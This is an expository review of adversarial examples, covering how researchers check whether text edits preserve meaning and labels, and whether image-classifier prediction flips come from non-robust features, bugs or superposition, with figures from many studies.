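*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the constraints an attack may have to meet into four kinds. For each, it gives an edit to Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates that kind of constraint.

- Meaning: the text must still say the same thing. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
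- Grammar: the edit must not introduce errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- Overlap: the two versions must share most of their characters. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" is just about legible but too far from the original.
- Non-suspicion: a reader must not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but Shakespeare never wrote "gonna".

Which constraints an edit should meet depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar and wording that doesn't look suspicious, because a teacher will read the essay too. A researcher looking for shortcuts isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the edit can look suspicious. But it must preserve the meaning, or at least the part that determines the correct answer. Changing fewer words also helps, because it leaves fewer possible causes if the model's prediction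 flips.

A grammatical mistake can leave a sentence's meaning intact. If the model's prediction then changes, the model still depends on surface form, but there are two possible reasons. TextFooler turned "A grating, emaciated flick" into "A grates, lanky flick", and BERT's prediction changed. Perhaps "lanky" went with one label in the training reviews, which would point to a shortcut. Or BERT may handle strings like "a grates" badly because it has hardly ever seen one. Odd but grammatical wording creates the same ambiguity, as in "Gargantuan character interaction" for "Great character interaction". To separate the two causes, a researcher needs a comparison edit that is just as clumsy but doesn't change the suspected cue.

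Adversarial edits often introduce grammatical errors. Morris and colleagues ran a rule-based grammar checker on texts edited by TextFooler and by a genetic attack, which repeatedly mutates and recombines edited texts and keeps the most promising ones. The checker found more errors in the edited version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Across 3,115 examples, it flagged "a" before a plural 294 times in the edited texts and 20 times in the originals.

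### Stricter filters, fewer flips

Morris and colleagues also asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning of the passage, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. One of TextFooler's failures changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a classifier would be right to change its prediction for that review.

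They then kept TextFooler's search but made its filters stricter. Guided by human ratings, they raised the required similarity to 0.9 for each replacement word and 0.98 for the whole sentence (the maximum is 1), and they added the grammar checker. The table gives the results against BERT on long film reviews (IMDB), business reviews (Yelp) and short film reviews (MR).

| Reviews | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters | Attack success, original filters | Attack success, strict filters |
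|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The similarity thresholds account for nearly all of the fall in success rates. The strict attack's rates were still only 15.0%, 5.8% and 11.6% without the grammar checker, but rose to 87.1%, 74.6% and 52.9% without the threshold for single words. One surviving flip is a real counterpart to the worked example about "film" and "films". Changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" at the start of a review switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

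The share of MR reviews with a genuine flip may be well above a tenth, because a strict filter throws away good edits along with bad ones. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) left TextFooler's filters loose and had people judge the results. Five annotators rated each pair of texts from 1 to 4 for similarity of meaning, and a pair passed if its average was at least 2.5. On MR, TextFooler flipped 96.4% of RoBERTa's predictions, and 43 of 100 sampled flips passed, which puts the real success rate at 41.5%. This is higher than the 10.6% above partly because the filters were looser and partly because the standard was much lower, at the middle of the scale rather than 4 out of 5. The models also differed.

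Herel and colleagues report that "up to 70%" of the examples are invalid. Their figures for TextFooler with its usual filter imply 57% for film reviews, 61% for hateful tweets, 73% for offensive tweets and 92% for Yelp reviews, so 70% is closer to the average than to the maximum. Yelp reviews are by far the longest of these texts, so an attack has to replace more words in them, and one bad replacement can change the meaning.

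Herel and colleagues blame the sentence encoder, which turns sentences into vectors for comparison. The usual encoder gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty". Such encoders learn largely by predicting which words or sentences occur near each other, and opposites tend to occur in similar contexts. As a replacement, they averaged the vectors of seven classifiers trained on labelled data, including the sentiment of reviews. This lowers the similarity of the "good" and "bad" sentences to 0.63 and raises the share of valid Yelp flips from 8% to 42%.

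This remedy can hide shortcuts. If the encoder, like the model under attack, learned from the labelled reviews to associate "films" with praise, it would place "film" and "films" far apart and reject the edits that could expose the shortcut in the model.

### Readers often keep the label and lose the meaning

Jin and colleagues got a far more favourable result from their own human study of TextFooler. Two native speakers compared 100 edited texts per task with the originals, and each pair scored 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous or 0 for dissimilar. The averages were 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for natural language inference. Morris and colleagues object that people asked about similarity may call two sentences similar just because they differ by only a few words. That may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because Herel and colleagues also asked about similar meaning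 and their annotators passed fewer than half of the film reviews.

A larger study helps to reconcile these results. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine different attacks. Reading one text at a time, participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. The edits therefore lowered accuracy by about 17 points, while people misjudged about 11% of reviews even without edits. Accuracy varied greatly between attacks. It was only 55.4% for two of them, BAE and CLARE, which is hardly better than guessing, but 85.9% for TextFooler, which is not significantly below the originals.

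When participants saw both versions side by side, however, they gave TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning, between "somehow" and "almost". TextFooler evidently often changes what a review says without changing whether it is favourable. Jin and colleagues' study fits this pattern, since their judges' labels for the original and altered film reviews agreed 92% of the time. The studies' results differ much more on meaning than on labels.

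A sentiment classifier only has to get the label right, so most of TextFooler's flips on reviews like these are real errors. But they are imperfect evidence that the classifier relies on irrelevant wording, because a replacement can turn strong praise into faint praise. The right label then stays the same, but a good classifier should become less confident, so some of the movement towards the wrong label is justified.

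Dyrmishi and colleagues also give a reason to distrust automatic grammar checks, which may miss many errors that readers notice. Participants reported new errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, whereas the checker that Morris and colleagues had used found errors in 17.7%.

### Keeping the answer without keeping the meaning

Depending on the task, an edit can preserve a text's meaning but change the right answer, or change the meaning but preserve the answer. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that decides whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right answer. Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review adds a detail but doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. Jin and colleagues point out that the same swap changes the right answer in natural language inference, because "A kid with red hat is running"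 implies that a kid is running but not that a girl is.

An edit that preserves the correct answer need not be a perfect paraphrase, but researchers still have to show why the answer stays the same. In paraphrase detection, a model decides whether two questions ask the same thing. *AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) inserts the same phrase into both questions. When "most people" became "most people whom I interviewed" in two equivalent questions about vehicle accessories, both questions changed meaning in the same way, so they remained equivalent. BERT nevertheless switched its answer from "paraphrase" to "non-paraphrase".

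The argument is weaker for some of the swaps in *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (Nolano, Blum and colleagues, 2024). Relation extraction is the task of naming the relation that a sentence states between two things. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" states that one created the other, and so does "Barack Obama painted the Mona Lisa", although it is false. Nolano and colleagues replaced the names in 6,277 sentences and measured performance by F1, a score that combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. Averaged over seven models or versions of models, F1 was

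- 48.1 when both new names came from other sentences stating the same relation,
- 39.2 when they were of the same type, such as people, but came from sentences stating other relations, and
- 16.0 when they were of a different type.

The average on the original data was 68.0, but this isn't an exact baseline because it comes from the full test set, which is more than twice as large. The first two kinds of swap are easier to compare because they use the same sentences, and the nine-point difference between them is good evidence that the models depend on which names appear. The score of 16.0 is harder to interpret. Many relations hold only between certain types of thing (a company can't have a spouse), so swapping in a name of a different type can make the original label wrong or the sentence absurd. In one example, Stratolaunch, an aerospace company, paints the Berlin Wall. The paper's headline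 loss of 48.5% combines results from all these swaps with results from tests that replaced the names with a blank placeholder.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) chose an answer-preserving edit because most attempts at paraphrase alter the meaning. They added a misleading sentence to the end of the SQuAD paragraph that contains the answer.

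1. Take the question and replace its nouns and adjectives with opposites, and its names and numbers with similar ones.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as another person's name.
3. Combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Have online workers correct the grammar and discard any statement that conflicts with the real answer.

In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph was John Elway. When the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added, a model answered "Jeff Dean".

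For each question, Jia and Liang's attack tried up to five added sentences and kept the one that lowered the score most. This cut the average F1 score of 16 published models from 75.4 to 36.4. (F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 100.) Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but this does not necessarily mean the added sentences misled people, because choosing the worst of several attempts also picks out ordinary mistakes. Only 27.3% of people's wrong answers after the edit came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang examined most closely.

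A fairer comparison adds one sentence chosen at random. People then scored 89.2, a loss of about 3 points, while the 16 models averaged 46.6, a loss of about 29. The human scores are needed to tell how much of the models' loss came from paragraphs that had become confusing for people too.

Jia and Liang call this fault overstability, meaning that the model misses a difference that matters, here between a sentence that answers the question and one that merely shares words with it. Oversensitivity is the opposite fault, in which a model reacts to a difference that doesn't matter, such as the faint pattern on the picture of the panda. The overstable model's likely shortcut is word matching. When one model withstood the attack, the question shared a four-word phrase with the original paragraph in 41.5% of cases, compared with 21.0% when the attack succeeded.

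Retraining on such examples raised one model's score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But the retrained model scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore last sentences and a few stock names.

### Language models as judges of meaning

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers now often ask a language model whether two texts are equivalent. The reported accuracy of these judges is often high but can be misleading. In *Brittlebench* (2026), the judge found only five failures among 2,400 edited texts and agreed with human annotators 94% of the time. If nearly all the edits preserve meaning, a judge that approves everything will also agree with people most of the time. A test of whether a judge notices changes in meaning therefore has to include texts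 whose meaning has definitely changed.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether judges notice changes in meaning. Each of 80 passages had one planted change in certainty, frequency or precision, such as "roughly 1.5 percent water" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". Four judges first saw the change alone, then saw it in a passage where a language model had reworded everything but the altered sentence. In a third condition, the judges' instructions for the reworded passage included a checklist of things to compare, such as negation, frequency and causal claims. The judges should have rejected every altered passage, but they approved many of them.

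| Judge | Change alone | Change in a reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Two of the judges caught almost every change when nothing else differed, but missed a quarter to a third of the same changes when the passage was also reworded. This makes them less reliable for checking attacks that paraphrase whole passages. The judges also sometimes noticed a change and approved it anyway. DeepSeek, for example, called a shift from "often" to "always" minor. That shift probably would be minor in sentiment analysis, but it can reverse the answer in natural language inference or fact-checking.

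The checklist's success is less certain than the table suggests. Kaliutau tested whether judges would accept a harmless change of heading, but not whether they would accept a good paraphrase of a whole passage, so the checklist may also make them reject many valid edits. In a sample of 24 reworded passages, 20 had possible shifts in meaning besides the planted one. The approvals were still wrong, but the checklist may have worked partly by drawing attention to those other shifts.

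Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found signs that language models checking whether edits preserve meaning accept some bad edits and reject some good ones. Two models vetted edits meant to add or remove a negation in a product review without changing the opinion, such as replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". They accepted 58% of the edits. Two language models then read the accepted edits and judged that 12% to 22% had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had damaged the text. On restaurant reviews, where people had written the edits and human labels confirmed that the relevant opinion was unchanged, the vetting accepted only 41%. Some of the rejected edits may have had other faults, but the vetting probably discarded many good ones.

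Human judgement is also an imperfect standard, because people disagree about whether a rewrite preserves meaning. For *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language researchers compared rewritten claims with the originals. They judged the meaning preserved 81.8% of the time overall, but one saw a change in 4.7% of cases and another in 32.7%. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a language model's judgements of equivalence with those of two people, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other, and the two people scored 0.63 with each other. The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, but annotators at this level of agreement will still differ on quite a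 few pairs.

Annotators may answer more consistently when the question is narrower. For *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three annotators decided whether two prompts set the same evaluation task, even if they looked different, and agreed at a kappa of 0.78. Where doubt remains, researchers can repeat the analysis with a stricter filter. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) kept only the paraphrases that every judge approved and found consistent results. Requiring unanimous approval guards against the quirks of a single judge but not against mistakes that all the judges make.

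### Letting the attacked model decide

*Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) tests natural language inference models using their own judgements of whether two wordings are equivalent. The test starts with a premise p and a hypothesis h that the model under attack has classified correctly. A language model rephrases h as h′, and the rephrasing counts only if the model under attack predicts that h′ follows from h and that h follows from h′. The experimenters then replace h with h′ and check whether the prediction changes.

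If it does, the model has contradicted itself. Suppose it predicts that

1. h follows from p,
2. h′ follows from h, and
3. h′ does not follow from p.

These predictions can't all be true. The other direction matters when p contradicts h, because if h follows from h′, then p must also contradict h′. We can tell that at least one of the predictions is wrong without asking a human to judge the meaning.

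A gap in the model's vocabulary could explain many of TextFooler's flips. The test also makes this explanation much less likely, because the model has to recognise the two wordings as equivalent before the test begins.

With ten rephrasings for each hypothesis, at least one caused a flip in 12.9% of cases on data like the models' training data, and in 23.7% on other collections. But the contradiction doesn't show which prediction was wrong. The model may have wrongly judged h and h′ to be equivalent, especially if it relies on shared words, since the two usually share many. Arakelyan and colleagues had two people check 100 pairs, and the checkers accepted 99%.

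That is reassuring about a typical pair, but less so about the pairs that flipped. If 1% of rephrasings are faulty, and the faults are independent, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of hypotheses have at least one faulty rephrasing among their ten. Many of these won't cause a flip, but a rephrasing that changes the meaning is more likely to cause one than a rephrasing that preserves it, so it would be better to check the pairs that flipped than a random sample of all pairs.

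### Wording that carries information

Arakelyan and colleagues count two sentences as equivalent if they have the same factual content, even if their nuances differ. But for some tasks, those nuances are evidence. For example, a model might sort patients' messages by urgency. One patient writes, "Chest a bit tight since this morning, probably nothing." An edited version reads, "My chest has been tight since this morning and I'm really scared." The reported symptom is much the same, so a judge who compares only the medical facts might approve the edit. If the model rates the second message as more urgent, it has not necessarily used a shortcut, because the patient's level of worry may be evidence of urgency.

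If tone or spelling is evidence of how ill a patient is, an edit that changes it may also change the right answer, however carefully the judges compared the two texts. A nurse might reasonably take fear as a sign that the pain is worse than the words suggest, and might worry about spelling mistakes from someone who normally writes well.

To check whether an edit preserves meaning, researchers can have people do the task as well as compare the texts. For example, nurses could be randomly assigned to read either the original message or the edited one and decide how urgent it is. If the nurses' decisions are the same on average for both versions but the model's are not, the model is reacting to something that experienced readers ignore. If the nurses' decisions and the model's shift by the same amount, the edit probably changed the evidence, and the model's changed decision is not a sign of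 a shortcut.

The nurses may also have the same bias as the model. If both take calm patients less seriously, they would agree and could both be wrong. Only patient outcomes could show whether frightened patients are in fact more seriously ill than calm ones who report the same symptoms. Human answers therefore control for what the edit did to the text, but they do not guarantee the right answer. An independent check is preferable where one exists, such as running the same tests on two versions of a computer program.

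| Criterion | How researchers check it | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | A program compares vectors for the two texts | "Good" and "bad" come out close together, and strict thresholds discard valid edits |
| Same meaning | People or language models compare the texts | People disagree, and language models miss changes in reworded passages |
| Same meaning for the attacked model | The model infers each wording from the other | The model may be wrong about the equivalence |
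| Same answer | A rule limits the edit, such as adding the same phrase to both questions | The rule may have exceptions, such as relations that hold only between certain types of thing |
| Same answer | Separate groups of people do the task on each version | People make ordinary mistakes and may share the model's bias |
| Good grammar and natural wording | A grammar checker or human readers look for new errors | The checker misses many errors that readers report |
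| Few changes (overlap) | A program counts the changed words or characters | A single word can reverse the meaning |
| No suspicion (needed only for hidden attacks) | Readers guess which texts a computer has altered | Readers also suspect some genuine texts |

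## Can a prediction flip without a shortcut?

Even when an edit leaves the right answer unchanged, a model's prediction may flip for a reason other than a shortcut. The model may have a flaw unrelated to any link between a cue and the label in its training data. Researchers have studied this most directly in image classifiers. They can change an image too slightly for anyone to see, so there is little doubt that the right answer stays the same. Small image models also take little compute to retrain, so researchers can check whether a flip depends on one particular network.

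### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many flips come from real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

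E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where δ is any change that the attacker may make to the image. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the worst allowed change makes its average negative.

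Suppose that one feature measures how furry an animal looks. Its average value of y · f(x) is 0.9, and an attacker can lower this to no less than 0.8. A second feature adds up a faint texture over thousands of pixels. Its average is 0.3, so it helps classify ordinary images, but tiny changes to all those pixels can lower the average to −0.2, which makes the feature point to the wrong class. Ordinary training optimizes for accuracy alone, so it favors the first kind of feature over the second only because the first predicts the label better.

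Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment to test whether real classifiers use such features. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a nine-class version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

1. They trained a classifier on the ordinary images.
2. For each training image they picked a wrong target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that paired each class with one particular wrong class.
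3. They changed the image very slightly so that the classifier predicted the target class.
4. They labelled the changed image with the target class. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat", for example.
5. They trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine-class ImageNet |
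|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get about 10% right on either collection. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new model would have learned quirks that predict nothing in ordinary photographs, and it would have done no better than guessing. Under the fixed rule it should have done even worse, because the visible content of the images taught it to label dogs as "cats". Yet it got 43.7% right. The faint changes must therefore have contained patterns that also mark the target class in ordinary images, and the new model often relied on those patterns although the visible content suggested a different class.

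The version with random labels is weaker evidence. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a model limited to ten robust features still reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly labelled images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains how this can happen. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. That shift is too small to make a dog look like a cat. But if the labels are random, the shift is the only part of the feature that correlates with the label, so a new model can learn the robust feature from it. Under the fixed labelling rule, the robust features point to the wrong class, and a shift of 0.1 can't reverse them. Goh's limited model reached only 6.8% under that rule, so the 43.7% result is stronger evidence.

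Eric Wallace also objected that the new model might simply be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it can't be copying the old model's weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. They say it must be copying features, which would help with ordinary test images only if they predicted the label there. Their example is a mediocre classifier that labels green pictures "frog". A model trained on its labels would also learn to go by green, and would often be right. This is a good reply, but it shows a limit of the experiment, because going by a green background is clearly a shortcut and would still pass the relabelling test. The test can establish that a feature predicts the label, but not whether the model ought to use it.

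### Flips without any such pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found a way to produce flips that contain no such pattern. An ordinary attack on a model f changes the image x step by step to lower the loss L(f, x, t), which is small when f predicts the target class t. Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same data from different random starting points, and minimised

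L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where the fᵢ are the ten other networks and y is the true class. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the others on the right one. A pattern that really predicted the target class would tend to sway all the networks, so the search has to find something peculiar to f.

The new attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as an ordinary attack (99.6%). However, when Nakkiran tested the images on a newly trained network that had not been used in the search, the ordinary attack made it predict the target class 52.1% of the time, and the new attack 0.8%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. A model trained on images from the ordinary attack classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for a model trained on images from the new attack. The second model had learned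 the visible content instead, and gave normal test images the wrong label prescribed by the rule 75.9% of the time.

So an attacker can flip the same classifier's prediction, within the same size limit, with or without using a predictive pattern. The kind of flip the attacker finds depends on the search method.

Nakkiran's other example has no shortcut to learn, because the only cue in the data is brightness, which is the right one. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple brightness-based classifier could withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But when Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost any test image. The network had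 been robust after one pass through the data. It became fragile as it overfitted, bending its decision boundary around the mislabelled images.

Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the bugs from a model would not remove all its adversarial examples.

Researchers also dispute the definition of a non-robust feature. Nakkiran points out that any robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all real images and different values only on altered ones. Every dataset then contains non-robust features by the formulas above, so it means little to say that a particular one does. Goh similarly describes a feature that combines a useful, robust part with a useless, brittle part. The definition counts this feature as useful and non-robust, although the brittle part predicts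 nothing. But an attack on it would reverse only the useless part, so a model trained on the relabelled images would fail on normal ones. The experiment is therefore a stricter test than the definition and deserves more weight.

### Sorting flips with retrained models

Given that both kinds of flip exist, one would like to know how common each is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, use the term adversarial bug for a flip that does not come from adding or removing a feature of the data. To identify such flips, they train four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points and average the copies' predicted probabilities. They then calculate

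JS(original, changed) / JS(typical pair).

JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The numerator compares the copies' average prediction for the original image with their average prediction for the changed one. The denominator is the average distance between the copies' predictions for two ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the class the attacked model now predicts. If the predictions for a normal dog and a normal cat are 0.80 apart, and the prediction for a dog that the attacked model now classifies as a cat has moved by 0.04, the ratio is 0.05. The copies' predictions hardly change, so the flip is probably a bug. A value near 1 means the change affects the copies' predictions about as much as swapping the dog for a real cat.

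The table gives results for an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. A strength of 1/255 means no pixel changes by more than one step on a scale of 255. The last three rows give the share of flips that count as bugs at thresholds of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

| | Strength 1/255 | Strength 3/255 | Strength 5/255 | Strength 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
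| Flips below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Flips below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Flips below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks produce mostly bugs, at least on the two looser cut-offs, and strong attacks produce hardly any. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a bug usually needs a smaller change than a non-robust feature does, and that attacks tend to use features of the data once the attacks are strong enough to change those features.

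The table gives bugs as a share of successful attacks, and that share can fall while the number of bugs rises. The network's accuracy without an attack was 94.1%, so the weakest attack flipped about 28 images in every 100, and the next one about 90. With the line at 0.10, the number of bugs therefore doubled from about 18 to 36 per 100 images, even though their share fell. Bugs also still exist at 8/255, the strength in the last column. Nakkiran's attack had that strength and found them for nearly every image, whereas ordinary attacks aren't designed to find them.

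A low value may not always indicate a bug, either. An image might be very close to the attacked model's decision boundary but well inside the right class for the four copies. A slight change in a pattern that all five models use could then flip the attacked model's prediction and barely affect the others. This is most likely with the weakest attack, which presumably succeeds on the images nearest the boundary. The figures of 51% and 64% may therefore include some flips that involve a shared pattern.

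Crawford and colleagues checked their measure in two ways. First, they repeated the relabelling experiment with random labels and got 62.0% accuracy from ordinary adversarial images, but 11.3%, close to guessing, from images made with Nakkiran's method. The second check uses augmentation, which means randomly mirroring, cropping, rotating and recolouring images during training. This encourages a model to learn features that survive these changes. If a prediction flip comes from one of these features, it should survive them too.

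| Adversarial images | Target class, after augmentation | True class, after augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Made not to transfer | 3.9% | 85.7% |

Before augmentation, the attacked model assigned at least 98% of both sets to the target class. A tiny rotation or crop undid most of the flips that didn't transfer, whereas the ordinary flips were about as stable as expected of a feature the model had learned. This is very good evidence that the two sets differ in kind. However, both sets came from attacks of strength 16/255, and one was deliberately built to contain bugs, so the check doesn't establish that every low-scoring flip from a weak attack is of the same kind. Crawford and colleagues also expect bugs and features to lie on a continuous spectrum.

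The two kinds also respond differently to changes in training, which can evidently remove many bugs while leaving the non-robust features in place. Around a bug, the attacked model's loss rises steeply in every direction the experimenters tried. Crawford and colleagues therefore tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that penalises a network if small changes to its weights raise its loss. At strength 1/255, the share of flips below 0.05 fell from 51.4% to 9.2%. But the change needed to flip the model through patterns that the copies shared was no larger than before, at about 0.013 per pixel. It was 0.051 for a network that had undergone adversarial training, which uses attacked images with their correct labels.

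Removing non-robust features from the data is much harder. Ilyas and colleagues tried to do this by rebuilding each training image to match the internal representation of an adversarially trained model. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and trained an ordinary network on the rebuilt images. Under attacks of strength 3/255, that network classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255 it classified only 2.0% correctly, while the adversarially trained model managed 61.6%. Only 6.4% of the flips at 8/255 scored below 0.05, so nearly all of them seem to have depended on non-robust features that the rebuilt images were supposed to lack.

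### When features share neurons

Some recent work attributes adversarial examples to the way networks store features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share neurons, so changing one also affects the readings of others.

Suppose a network must identify which of three classes has the most evidence in an input, but can store the evidence in only two numbers. It assigns the classes the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), multiplies each direction by the evidence for its class, and stores the sum. A class's score is the dot product of this stored pair and the class's direction. If the evidence for the three classes is 0.5, 0.4 and 0, the scores are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.02, and the first class wins. Adding 0.1 to the evidence for the third class changes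 the scores to 0.44, 0.48 and 0.12, so the second class wins, although the first still has the most evidence. The prediction flips because two numbers can't store the evidence for three classes separately, not because the third class predicts the second in the data.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a task of this kind. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. When it had fewer, attacks worked, and robustness fell as the number of classes per dimension rose. In image classifiers, they tested whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the classes it wasn't aimed at. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they compressed the final representation to two dimensions and 0.16 when they allowed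 it ten. Sharing dimensions therefore explains a great deal when a network has far fewer dimensions than classes, and much less otherwise. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that sharing is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition, in which features share neurons, may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In their toy models, more sharing went with more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. They could not control sharing in a real image classifier, so they measured it indirectly, by how well a second network could reconstruct the classifier's internal activity from a few features at a time. Reconstruction was better in models with adversarial training, which suggests less sharing. Bereska et al. (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy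 Compression*, used a different measure and found that adversarial training can increase the number of features while improving robustness. Their results depended on how hard the task was relative to the size of the network, so it is too early to call superposition the general explanation.

This research also affects what one can infer from transfer, when an attack on one model works on another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different starting points on the same task. When the inputs for different classes varied independently, only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way and 98% of attacks transferred. High transfer indicates that the data gave the models something in common, but this may be a similar arrangement of features rather than a pattern that the attack reverses. Low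 transfer indicates that the particular flip is peculiar to one model, but other models may still have the same kind of flaw, as every network in the 5% condition did.

### Is a non-robust feature a shortcut?

Non-robust features work on ordinary test images, but that doesn't show they aren't shortcuts, because shortcuts such as the source tag on the horse pictures work there too. Whether a non-robust feature is a shortcut depends on what the task is about.

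Whether a non-robust feature is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task is to label a picture as a person would, a texture too faint for people to see is a shortcut, because people don't use it and an attacker can make the model fail by changing it while the visible animal stays the same. But the task may instead be to predict, by whatever means, which label goes with a photograph from a certain source. The texture is then as legitimate a cue as a tail, and it misleads the model only when an attacker changes it. Ilyas and colleagues stress that nothing in ordinary training leads a classifier to treat the two cues differently.

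The first view is more natural for most uses of an image classifier. Still, a pattern that people can't see may be a real property of the object in the image. If a model detects a disease from a faint texture in a scan, the texture may come from the diseased tissue or from the scanner. An attack would reverse the texture equally easily in both cases, but we would expect the model to fail at a hospital with a different scanner only if the texture came from the scanner.

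Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, make this distinction for ordinary photographs. A non-robust feature might respond to an accident of how the images were collected, or to a small part of a meaningful pattern, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained a model on images relabelled under the fixed rule, so it should have learned mainly non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only robust ones. On nine-class ImageNet, the model classified 22% to 24% of them correctly, about twice the rate for guessing, so they concluded that the two kinds of feature respond to overlapping patterns. On CIFAR-10 it got only 11% to 14% right, barely above chance. They also made their test images with the method that Crawford and colleagues later found leaves non-robust features in. Some non-robust features may well respond to parts of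 meaningful patterns, but this experiment doesn't show how many do.

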